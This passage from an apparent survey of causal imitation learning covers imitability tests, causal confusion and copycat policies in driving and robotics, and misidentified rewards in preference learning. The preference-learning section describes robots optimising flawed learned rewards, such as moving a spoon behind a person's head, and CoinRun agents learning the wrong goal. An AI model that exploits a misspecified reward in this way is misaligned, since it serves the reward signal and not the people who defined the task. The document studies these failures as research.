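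Their example uses drone recordings of motorway traffic. The recordings show $Z$, the speeds and positions of a driver's car and the car ahead, and $X$, the driver's acceleration. They don't show $L$, the tail light of the car ahead, or $Y$, how well things turned out. A causal diagram has an arrow from each factor to everything it directly influences. Here arrows run from $Z$ and $L$ to $X$, because the driver reacts to both, and from $Z$, $L$ and $X$ to $Y$, because all three affect the outcome. Another arrow runs from $Z$ to $L$.

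The driver's performance is *imitable* if the records alone determine a policy $\pi$ for which

$$P(y \mid do(\pi)) = P(y)$$

in every model that fits the diagram. The left side is the distribution of outcomes when the learner's policy chooses the action, and the right side is the distribution the expert achieved. "Every model" is the demanding part. The learner doesn't know how strong each influence is, so it needs a policy that would match the expert whatever the strengths turned out to be.

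Zhang and colleagues prove that the expert's performance is imitable if and only if some set of recorded factors blocks every path between the action $X$ and $Y$ that remains once all arrows leaving $X$ are deleted. These factors must all be available to the policy, and the action must not influence any of them. If such a set exists, the learner should copy how often the expert takes each action given those factors and ignore everything else.

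A path here is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point. A set of factors blocks a path if it includes a factor on the path that passes influence from one neighbour to the other, or one that influences both neighbours. A path is also blocked at any factor that both its neighbours influence, unless the set includes that factor or something it influences.

The tail-light diagram fails the test because deleting the arrow from $X$ to $Y$ leaves the path $X \leftarrow L \rightarrow Y$, which only $L$ could block, and $L$ isn't recorded. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, each factor is 0 or 1 and the driver always earns the full reward of 1, but a clone that reproduces $P(x \mid z)$ perfectly earns 0.5. The two-door example fails for the same reason, since the prize's position influences both the expert's choice and the result.

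Suppose instead that, given the speeds and positions, the light makes no difference to how well a given acceleration turns out, and drivers react to it only out of habit. The diagram then has no arrow from $L$ to $Y$. The remaining paths are $X \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$ and $X \leftarrow L \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$, and $Z$ blocks both. The performance is imitable, and the learner only has to copy $P(x \mid z)$. It will often accelerate when the driver would have held back because of the light, but this doesn't make its performance worse.

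So a hidden factor is harmful if it is a confounder that the learner has no way to block, but not if it influences only the decision. A learner can even do without an important fact if the records contain its causes. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who reacts to car horns, and a learner that has cameras but no microphone. The horns depend entirely on the cars in front, behind and to the side. With cameras in all three directions, the learner can reproduce the driver's decisions exactly. Without the side camera, no policy scores more than 0.5 in their example, while the driver scores 1.

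The test also shows that using more of the record can make imitation worse. In another version of the traffic example, the recordings show whether a driver on the left brakes. He brakes because of the hidden tail light and the weather. The recordings leave out the weather, which also affects the outcome. Arrows from the light and the weather therefore meet at his braking, and a learner that uses his braking opens a path from the action through the light and the weather to the outcome.

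Zhang and colleagues trained one learner only on the speed of the car ahead and another on both that speed and the left-hand driver's braking. They measured the distance between each learner's distribution of rewards and the first driver's, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance was 0.0018 for the learner with less information and 0.2937 for the one with more. Including the left-hand driver's braking would have improved predictions of what the first driver did, so anyone who chose between the learners by predictive accuracy would have picked the worse one.

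### What can be recovered when the test fails

A diagram that fails the test has at least one model in which imitation is impossible, but the records may rule that model out. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a *surrogate*, a recorded factor $S$ that carries all of the action's influence on the reward. If a policy produces the same distribution of $S$ as the expert did, it also produces the same distribution of rewards, even though nobody recorded them. With two possible actions, $x_0$ and $x_1$, the learner has to find probabilities for which

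$$\pi(x_0)\,P(s \mid do(x_0)) + \pi(x_1)\,P(s \mid do(x_1)) = P(s)$$

Suppose $s$ means keeping a safe distance, which the expert does 60 per cent of the time (the numbers here are invented). Always braking would keep a safe distance 80 per cent of the time, and never braking would do so 30 per cent of the time. A learner that brakes at random 60 per cent of the time matches the expert's rate of keeping a safe distance, since $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6$.

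The forced probabilities on the left have to come from somewhere, and a hidden factor may influence both $X$ and $S$. They can still be calculated if the action affects $S$ only through a recorded step $W$ that the hidden factor doesn't touch:

$$P(s \mid do(x)) = \sum_w P(w \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(s \mid x', w)\, P(x')$$

The first term is how often the action leads to each value of $W$. The inner sum is the effect of $W$ on $S$, averaged over the actions the expert took. In a test where $W$ was an image of a handwritten digit, a learner that used this approach was off by 0.063, compared with 0.190 for a plain clone.

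One of their examples shows that a learner can do worse by matching how often an expert takes each action. The expert succeeds 82 per cent of the time, and so does a learner that takes the same action every time. A learner that matched the expert's frequencies would succeed only about 70 per cent of the time, because it would take the other action at moments unconnected with the expert's reasons.

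However, the equation often has no solution. If the expert in the braking example kept a safe distance 95 per cent of the time, no mixture of 80 and 30 per cent would equal that. In the two-door example, the expert wins every time, but any blind choice wins only half the time. The method can match an expert only when a learner could do as well without his private knowledge, so it is least useful where that knowledge helps him most.

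### Several decisions, and special circumstances

Most tasks involve more than one decision, and passing a similar test for each decision separately isn't enough. Kumor and colleagues give an example with two hidden coin tosses, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. The expert's first action, also 0 or 1, matches the first toss. A recorded signal is then 1 if the two tosses differ and 0 if they don't, and his second action matches the signal. The reward is 1 if the second toss is heads and the two actions differ, or if it is tails and they are the same. Otherwise the reward is 0, so the expert always gets 1.

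The learner sees everything the expert used to choose the second action, and a standard criterion for sequences of decisions holds. But the learner doesn't see the toss, so its first action can't reliably match it. The expert's first action always matched, so the second action the learner copies from the expert no longer fits. No policy earns more than 0.5 on average.

The correct test, the sequential π-backdoor, works backwards from the last decision. For each decision, the researcher redraws the diagram so that the learner makes all the later ones using only the factors it has. The decision passes if, in the redrawn diagram, it meets the single-decision test or no longer affects the reward. Kumor and colleagues prove that the expert is imitable exactly when every decision passes. The second way of passing matters because a learner can get an early decision wrong and still do as well as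 the expert if its later decisions make the early one irrelevant.

Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, use the fact that some influences operate only in certain circumstances. A driver's speed normally depends on the speed limit. If the records don't include the limit, a learner will copy an average speed, and may crash on a winding road or hold up a motorway. But in heavy traffic, drivers go as fast as the traffic lets them and the limit has no effect. The diagram for heavy traffic therefore has no arrow from the speed limit to the driver's speed, and may pass where the general diagram fails.

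The learner can match the expert overall only if the diagram for each circumstance passes. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that this is also sufficient if the factors that define the circumstances depend only on each other. In general, deciding whether an expert can be imitated becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method is always fast, whereas the ordinary single-decision test takes one quick check.

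A change in circumstances can also let the learner estimate an effect that the records otherwise obscure. In the researchers' economic example, a company sets its prices according to demand, which isn't in the records, so the records don't show how prices alone affect sales. In a recession, when customers are scarce at any price, the company stops adjusting to demand. The learner can then estimate the effect of price on sales from the recession records and use that estimate in good times too. In a simulation of a similar company, the expert earned an average reward of 1.367, the researchers' method 1.358 and two simple ways of copying the expert about 1.19. The method could do this only because the researchers had specified which influence disappears in which circumstance.

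### What the expert saw and what nobody saw

So far, the hidden factor has been something the expert knew. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, point out that records also contain many disturbances that neither the expert nor the learner saw. A learner should recover as much as it can of what the expert saw and remove the disturbances. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) makes the same distinction, between privileged information and noise that contaminates the demonstrations.

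Shao and colleagues' example is the pricing of airline tickets. Experts set a profit margin using their knowledge of seasons and events, which isn't in the data. Operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin, then push the price up or down. If $s_t$ is the recorded situation at step $t$, the recorded action is

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^{\varepsilon}_t$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $u^o_t$ is what the expert saw and $u^{\varepsilon}_t$ is noise. In their simulation, high costs raise the price and also lower the recorded profit, which is part of the situation. Low profits and high prices therefore occur together for a reason that has nothing to do with the expert's judgement. A clone will treat the higher price as his response to the low profit and learn to make it.

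To remove the noise, Shao and colleagues use an *instrument*. This is a recorded factor that helps to predict the situation, has no connection with the noise, and affects the action only through the situation and what the expert saw. They get one from the past. If operating costs at one time are unrelated to costs $k$ or more steps earlier, then the history up to step $t-k$ is unconnected with the current noise, but it still helps to predict the current situation. Among cases with the same old history, the noise averages out to zero, so a correct policy $\pi_h$ has to satisfy

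$$\mathbb{E}\left[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\right] = 0$$

where $h_t$ is the whole history up to step $t$. Their algorithm, DML-IL, first learns to generate plausible recent events from an old history. It then fits the policy to these generated events instead of the recorded ones, whose noise also affected the recorded action.

The same histories help the learner infer what the expert saw. Seasons change slowly, so prices and profits over recent weeks give a good idea of the current season. In the other three tasks, simulated walking robots have to move at a target speed that the expert knows but the records leave out. Shao and colleagues rescaled the recorded positions by the target speed, so a learner can recover that speed from how quickly the positions change.

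Each learner trained on 40 recordings of 500 steps. In the ticket task, plain cloning did little better than acting at random. Cloning with access to the history did no better than that, which shows that inferring the season doesn't help if the learner also copies the noise. A method that removed the noise but ignored the season did considerably better, and DML-IL did best. Its advantage shrank as $k$ grew, because an older history predicts the present less well. At $k = 20$ it did about as well as the method that ignored the season.

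Shao and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the learner can lose over a task of $T$ steps:

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat{\pi}_h) \leq T^2\left(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta\right)$$

$J$ is now total reward instead of cost. The learning error is $\varepsilon$, $\nu$ grows as the instrument gets weaker, and $c$ depends on the noise. The last term, $\delta$, measures how much of what the expert saw stays unknown to someone who has the history. More data reduces $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$. At the two doors, the learner must choose before there is any history for the method to use.

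### Taking one's own action for an expert's

A learner that infers what an expert saw from what he did faces a new danger once it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes this danger with a game almost identical to the two doors. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the model has learned from an expert who knows which is which. The model is right that when the expert opens the left box, the prize is in it.

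The model then has to choose for itself, and samples a box from the expert's frequencies. Suppose it picks the left one. If it treats this action as it would the expert's, it concludes that the prize must be on the left. Writing $\theta$ for the prize's position and $a$ for the chosen box, the calculation is

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$$

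The model would be just as certain if it had picked the other box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which says nothing about where the prize is:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The arithmetic is the same as for the queen sacrifice, but the chess program used the wrong probability to choose its move, while this model draws a false conclusion from a choice it has already made. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* uses the term "causal delusions" for the effects of noise that the expert doesn't see. Ortega and colleagues' game has no such noise, and the expert knows the hidden fact.

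A single false belief may do little harm if the game ends there, but in a longer task it can stop the model from learning. Suppose one of two roads to work stays clear for a month, and an expert who knows which one it is takes it nine days out of ten. A driver arrives on time on 60 per cent of days by the clear road and 40 per cent by the other. A model that starts without knowing which road is clear takes the left one and arrives late.

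Being late lowers the probability that the left road is the clear one to 40 per cent, or odds of 2 to 3. But if the model also counts its own choice as an expert's, it multiplies these odds by 9 and gets 86 per cent. After a second late arrival by the same road, the correct probability is 31 per cent, but the model's is 97 per cent. The model's confidence in the bad road rises with each late arrival, when it should fall.

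In a longer task, then, the model should choose its next action from

$$P(A_{t+1} \mid do(a_{1:t}),\, o_{1:t})$$

which treats its past actions $a$ as interventions and the observations $o$ as ordinary evidence. In practice it can draw a guess about the hidden fact from its current beliefs, do what an expert who knew that fact would do, and update its beliefs only on the result. Statisticians know this procedure as Thompson sampling. Under broad conditions it ends up behaving like the expert.

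That would eventually put the model on the clear road, but it wouldn't make a learner listen at the doors. Whichever door the learner guesses, an expert who knew the clock was there would open it without listening. Treating actions as interventions corrects what the learner believes after acting, but the learner still considers only actions that a fully informed expert would take.

Ortega and colleagues extend the warning to programs that choose an action by predicting what experts did when they reached a certain goal. Conditioning the prediction on success supplies false information about the hidden fact, because it shifts the model towards circumstances in which success was likely. In the earlier example with 10,000 chess positions, experts sacrificed their queen in 1.9 per cent of all games but 3.4 per cent of the games they won. A crude program that imitated only the winners would therefore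 give up its queen nearly twice as often as one that imitated all the experts.

The danger is smaller when the observations reveal the hidden fact. Once Shao and colleagues' policy is in use, its input history also includes its own actions. But in their robot tasks, the rescaled positions reveal the target speed, so the policy has better evidence than those actions. They report that other researchers have avoided the delusion by training with an expert who answers questions, as in DAgger, or with a simulator.

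### Who supplies the diagram

All these methods except ADVISOR depend on assumptions about what causes what, which a person usually has to supply. The two tail-light diagrams differ by one arrow, from the light to the outcome, and the same recordings fit both. If a researcher leaves the arrow out by mistake, the test passes, and the learner copies $P(x \mid z)$ and gets a reward of 0.5 where the driver got 1. The recordings don't include the reward, so they wouldn't reveal the error.

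Ortega and colleagues show that the direction of causation matters just as much. Suppose a conjuror waits until someone opens a door and then slips the prize behind it. The records look the same as those of the expert who knew where the prize was, because the prize is always behind the open door. But now opening the left door causes the prize to be there, so if the left door is forced open, the probability that the prize is behind it is 1, not 0.5. A model that had seen only the records couldn't tell which case it was in.

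Drawing too many arrows is safer than drawing too few. Each extra arrow allows more possible models, so a policy that passes the test with the arrow will also work without it. But a researcher who adds an arrow wherever one seems possible will soon have a diagram in which nothing is imitable.

The diagram also depends on who is learning. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) treats every factor that the expert sees and the imitator doesn't as an additional unobserved confounder in the imitator's diagram. For example, if a gust of wind changes a recorded direction and also makes the expert turn, the imitator learns to turn whenever it sees that direction. Whoever draws the diagram therefore has to know what the expert was attending to, which the records omit. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the graphical test as the way to decide whether cloning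 is feasible, and it too takes the diagram as given.

Researchers usually test these methods on data whose causes they know, so there is little evidence about how badly the methods perform when their assumptions are wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe their test data as synthetic, although one set draws on real car journeys. Shao and colleagues did measure the effect of one wrong assumption. In two tasks where the noise lasted 10 steps, they set DML-IL to assume that it lasted fewer. On their reward scale, 1 is what the expert earns without noise and 0 is what acting at random earns.

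| Assumed length of the noise (true length 10) | Half Cheetah robot | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 steps | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 steps | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 steps | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 steps | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 step | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The robot's reward changed little with a moderate error, then fell by half when the assumed length went from 6 steps to 5. In ticket pricing, the reward fell steadily from the start. The robot's results had standard deviations between 0.12 and 0.31, so the small differences near the top of its column mean little.

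Overestimating the duration is safer, since an older history is still a valid instrument, though a weaker one. Shao and colleagues say that data generally can't establish the true length, although some tests can cast doubt on a proposed one. They also must assume that the noise is added to the expert's action. That may be reasonable for wind acting on a drone or costs added to a price, but they warn that it is typically false in healthcare.

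## When a learner copies a sign of the decision

A learner can also go wrong because the record contains too much information. Suppose a camera inside a car films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on the film can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly from the light. When the network drives, only its own braking can turn the light on, so the light stays off and the network never brakes.

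De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) use this example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* to introduce causal confusion, in which an imitator relies on a recorded feature that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. A network that couldn't see the dashboard would drive better, because the best remaining sign of braking would be the pedestrian in the road. The car is only an illustration, and their experiments use simpler tasks.

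In the queen story, the program couldn't see the grandmaster's reason. Here the learner can see the reason, but it can also see a feature that predicts the action better. The observed and forced probabilities differ again. When the light is on, the driver is nearly always braking, but if a mechanic switched it on from under the dashboard, the driver would keep driving as before.

### Why recorded driving hides the fault

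A made-up recording shows why testing on more film doesn't reveal the problem. It contains 10,000 images, taken ten times a second. The driver stops for a pedestrian 20 times and brakes for 50 images each time. The light lags one image behind his braking, so each stop starts with one image of a pedestrian with the light off and ends with one image of a clear road with the light on.

The rule "brake when the light is on" is therefore wrong in 40 images, or 0.4 per cent. Suppose that in 1 per cent of images, at random, the network is wrong about whether a pedestrian is in the way. The rule "brake for pedestrians" is then wrong in 100 images. The first rule also makes fewer errors on a second recording, because the light lags by one image there too. But a car that follows this rule never begins to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

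Using both signs doesn't solve this. When the light is off and the network detects a pedestrian, the detection is correct about 20 times and false about 90 times, because clear roads are much more common. The most accurate prediction is still that the driver isn't braking, and a recording a hundred times as long wouldn't change that.

### Adding the last action to the input

De Haan and colleagues took tasks that a clone could already learn and added a sign of the expert's last action to the input. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. The input to both is a short list of numbers, so they added the last action as another number. In three Atari games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, they printed a digit for the last action in a corner of the picture. For comparison, they trained identical networks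 on the same demonstrations, but replaced the extra number with random noise in MountainCar and Hopper and left out the digit in the Atari games.

Clones that saw the added sign either needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as clones without it or never earned it, even though their prediction error on new demonstrations was close to zero. In Pong, the clone that saw the added digit predicted the expert's moves better than the clone that didn't, but played worse. De Haan and colleagues show the size of these losses only in graphs.

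Neither of two statistics computed from the recordings alone could pick out the false cause in MountainCar. The first was the information each factor shared with the next action. The last action, which was the false cause, shared 0.65 bits, while the two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71. The second, a standard test, measures how much information each factor adds about the next action once the previous situation and action are known. All three factors fell below 0.03 bits, so the test would have rejected the true causes along with the false one. It fails because the previous situation and action completely determine the current situation.

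The learner therefore has to try things out. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, by hiding a random selection in each training example and telling the network which ones were hidden:

$$\pi_G(X) = f\left([X \odot G,\; G]\right)$$

Here $X$ is the list of inputs, and $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that keeps some inputs and sets the others to zero. With $n$ inputs, there are $2^n$ possible choices of $G$. Each is a causal graph, or a guess about which inputs cause the expert's action.

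The researchers chose between the graphs in two ways. In the first, the learner performed the task with different subsets of inputs, and a regression of total reward on the subset showed which inputs helped. In the second, the learner collected the situations where its candidate policies disagreed most, asked the expert what to do in them, and favoured the subsets whose policies matched the answers.

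Trial runs identified the right inputs in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of attempts and recovered most of the lost reward. In Pong and UpNDown, they made the clone perform as well as one that never saw the digit, and in Enduro they helped considerably. Expert queries also identified the right inputs in MountainCar and Hopper but recovered only part of the reward, and they didn't work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

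The method needs inputs that each represent one thing. For the games, a separate network first had to compress each picture into 30 or 50 numbers, in the hope that the digit would be stored in different numbers from the ball and paddles. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed MountainCar's three inputs, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid both rewards and queries by setting each demonstration's starting situation. This breaks some of the accidental links between features, and their algorithm uses the result to decide which features to hide. The algorithm also assumes that the features are separate, and they applied it to two simple control tasks.

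### Cars that stay stopped

The evidence from driving comes from simulators. De Haan and colleagues reprint a result by Dequan Wang and others, who trained driving networks in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's recent path as an input. The network given the path was better at predicting recorded driving. But when it drove in the game, it covered little more than half the distance the other network did, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

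Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that a network can make a similar mistake with only the car's current speed. Their network receives one camera image and the speed, which it needs to determine whether to accelerate or brake. In the training data, a stopped car, for instance at a red light, nearly always stays still for the next tenth of a second. The network learns to associate zero speed with not accelerating, so once the car has stopped, it may never start again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

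The researchers recorded an automated driver in one town of a simulator and trained networks on 10 or 100 hours of its driving. The table gives results on empty roads, where a car has no traffic to wait for.

| Test conditions | Trips completed, 10 hours | Trips completed, 100 hours | Ran out of time, 10 hours | Ran out of time, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
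| New weather | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| New town | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town and weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

With ten times as much data, the car ran out of time about ten times as often in the least familiar conditions, but not in the other conditions. It hadn't become more careful, because it also ran red lights more often there, 78 per cent of the time compared with 64. This comparison doesn't prove much, because a car can run out of time for other reasons, and the same network trained from a different random start can give quite different results. But Codevilla and colleagues also measured the share of trips that failed because the car had stood still for at least 8 seconds without trying to move. That share grew with the amount of data, including when they averaged over four training runs.

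More data didn't help because all 100 hours came from one town and most driving is routine. Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which pushes it to detect features such as free road and traffic lights. On empty roads in the new town and weather, this raised the share of completed trips from 66 to 90 per cent. In regular traffic, the share rose only from 54 to 56 per cent, and some cars still stopped and never restarted.

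### Policies that repeat themselves

A network can work out the last action without being told. Two successive images show how a car has moved, and so roughly what the driver did in between. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call the result the copycat problem. They expect it wherever an expert's actions change slowly and the learner can recover past actions from its observations.

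They tested this on six simulated robots, giving the learner the positions of the joints but not their speeds. Seeing two moments instead of one lets a learner work out the speeds, but also the last action. Clones that saw two moments repeated their own actions. For Hopper, one of the robots, a separate network that saw only past actions predicted the clone's next action with about an eighth of the error it made on the expert's. Some clones controlling the Half Cheetah, a running robot, never got it to move.

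Deleting the last action would also delete useful information, because the next action usually resembles it. Wen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to recover the last action from the policy's internal summary of its observations, and trained the policy to prevent this. The second network also received the correct next action as input, so information that the two actions share doesn't help it, and the policy only has to remove the rest of the information about the last action. The full method also limits how much information the summary can carry.

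| Robot | Clone, one moment | Clone, two moments | Two moments, last action removed | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| Half Cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

In these tasks, the second moment helped plain clones, but much less than it could have. So more input doesn't always make an imitator worse, even when it also reveals the last action.

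Prediction error was again misleading on Hopper. A version of the corrected policy without the limit on information had more than ten times the plain clone's error in predicting the expert's next action, but scored 683 to the clone's 293. De Haan and colleagues' method did worse than the plain two-moment clone on all four robots it could handle. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's need for separate features. Wen and colleagues' own method did not yet improve results significantly when the input was images.

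### The dispute over shifted situations

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, attribute the problem to covariate shift rather than causality. Covariate shift is a difference between the situations in the recordings and those the learner's own actions lead to. If the learner brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it has just braked, so it brakes again. De Haan and colleagues instead treat the previous situation and action as a confounder, because they influence both the current situation and the expert's next action. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner in those experiments sees every relevant variable, so with enough recordings of every combination of circumstances, a clone would learn that the driver responds to the pedestrian whatever the light shows.

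In the invented recording, a network that recognised every pedestrian could predict the driver without error, and enough data would teach it to. Spencer and colleagues call this the easy case. For a network that misjudges 1 per cent of images, they propose a method called ALICE. In one version it weights each recorded situation $s$ by how much more often the learner meets it than the expert did:

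$$w(s) = \frac{P_{\text{learner}}(s)}{P_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

A car that never brakes would meet pedestrians with its light off in about 1,000 images out of 10,000, if they stayed in view as long as before. The driver met them that way in only 20, so each of those images gets a weight of 50. When the light is off and the network detects what looks like a pedestrian, the weighting raises the share of cases in which braking is right from 18 to 92 per cent. The network therefore learns to brake without anyone hiding the light or questioning the driver. Braking changes the situations the car gets into, so the weights need recalculating. The method needs a simulator to find out which situations the learner gets into, and recordings with at least a few examples of each. Without such examples, training may require asking an expert, as in DAgger.

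De Haan and colleagues also describe causal confusion as an effect of shifted situations, but the two accounts differ on how to repair it. If the problem is reliance on a false cause, removing the sign should help even when the learner trains on the same situations. Training on the right situations should help if the problem is the shift, even with the sign still in the input. Spencer and colleagues also expect a plain clone to cope with the sign in the easy case.

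Experiments support the first two predictions. De Haan and colleagues' clones and Wen and colleagues' clones both did better without the sign, with no new situations added. But de Haan and colleagues also ran DAgger with the last action still in the input. Performance recovered after hundreds of expert labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Another method, GAIL, trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. In Hopper, GAIL learned about equally well with and without the sign, though it needed about 1,500 practice runs.

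Spencer and colleagues come closest to testing the third prediction directly, in an appendix. They trained plain clones on 25 demonstrations, with and without the last action, using larger networks and longer training on the robot tasks. In MountainCar the clone scored −105 with the last action and −108 without it, so the loss that de Haan and colleagues found did not appear. The Walker's score fell from 5,349 to 4,451 and the Ant's from 3,353 to 2,919, but both drops are small compared with the differences between training runs. The comparison leaves out Hopper and the Atari games, where de Haan and colleagues also found the fault.

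Spencer and colleagues seem to be right that a learner can keep the misleading sign and still do well. Removing the sign is much easier for someone who knows which one it is. Their paper leaves their own repair untested, because plain cloning already did nearly as well as the expert on most of the benchmarks. They also didn't test learners with a partial view, such as Wen and colleagues' robots or Codevilla and colleagues' car, which learned from an automated driver that had access to the exact position of everything around it. They accept that if a real confounder is hidden, imitation can fail even with unlimited data.

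### Rewards learned from comparisons

A program can make the same mistake about what people want. In preference learning, people compare pairs of attempts at a task, and a reward model learns to give the preferred attempt a higher score. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two attempts, the model's probability that a person prefers $B$ is

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

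A second program then learns by trial and error to earn a high score.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated about 52,000 comparisons for each task from a known reward instead of asking people, so they could check exactly what the model had got wrong.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
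|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between the spoon and the mouth, which becomes negative and keeps falling once the spoon has passed the mouth. It therefore gave its highest scores to a spoon moving behind the person's head. The learned reward rated this behaviour above that of a robot trained on the true reward, so the program trained to maximise the learned reward had worked correctly.

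The feeding error arose partly because the examples hardly ever showed a spoon behind the head. The reaching task is more like the brake light example. Its true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the model also received the joints' angles and speeds, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, the robot performed drastically better, but the model's accuracy on new comparisons improved only slightly. Across their experiments, that accuracy poorly predicted how well the robot would do.

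A clone drifts into unfamiliar situations by accident, whereas a program that maximises a learned reward is pushed towards whatever the reward model overrates, often in situations that the comparisons didn't cover. Even when the reward is correct, a program can learn the wrong goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training and programs learned to run right instead of getting the coin.

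### Robots with longer memories

*BPP* (2026) explains that few robot policies trained by imitation use past observations, because adding them often makes performance worse. It argues that copying the last action is only part of the problem, since a policy can also pick up many irrelevant patterns from a long series of images. It instead shows the policy a few meaningful frames from the past. *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) keeps the whole history but lets the policy consult only the most relevant parts. It also trains the policy to answer questions about the video, to help it focus on what matters for the task. This did significantly better than shortening or compressing the history, in simulation and on two kinds of real robot.

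Hiding one sign may lead the learner to copy another. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone's policy copied its last velocity command. When the developers withheld the command, the policy relied instead on the drone's measured velocity, which follows the command closely. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) still treats this copying as a significant challenge for driving. One remedy it describes is to hide the car's past positions in half of the training examples, so that the network also has to learn from the rest of the scene.

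A policy without memory can rely on irrelevant objects instead. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that finds a coffee cup by looking for a bowl, because the cup always stood beside the bowl during training. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) shows that ACT, a widely used policy, does worse when someone removes six irrelevant cubes that were on the table during training. *What Matters, When?* (2026) calls visual robustness unresolved even in vision-language-action models, which learn from large collections of images and text before they learn to control a robot. It is less clear whether the problem shrinks as these models grow. Codevilla and colleagues varied the amount of driving data, but they used a network that is small by current standards.

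Recording more about how the expert decides can help. *GABRIL* (2025) tracks the expert's eyes during the demonstrations and trains the policy to attend to what the expert looked at. In the brake-light example, a record of the driver's gaze would show him watching the pedestrian. Gaze data would help less if the expert also glanced at the misleading sign, as drivers glance at their speedometers.

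## Medical records that carry doctors' judgement

A program that drives a car acts on what it has learned, but a medical prediction model usually only estimates what will happen to a patient, and a doctor or hospital decides what to do. An accurate estimate can still lead to a bad decision, because it is based on patients whom earlier doctors had treated using their own judgement.

### Asthma and pneumonia

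In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Pneumonia had led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, at a cost of over 3 billion dollars. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. They used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia, about 11 per cent of whom died. Each record contained 46 facts from the start of the stay, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma.

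The models learned from 9,847 of these patients and then picked out the safest of the other 4,352. When each model picked about 30 per cent of this second group, fewer than 1.5 per cent of those patients died.

One of the eight methods learned if-then rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of these rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

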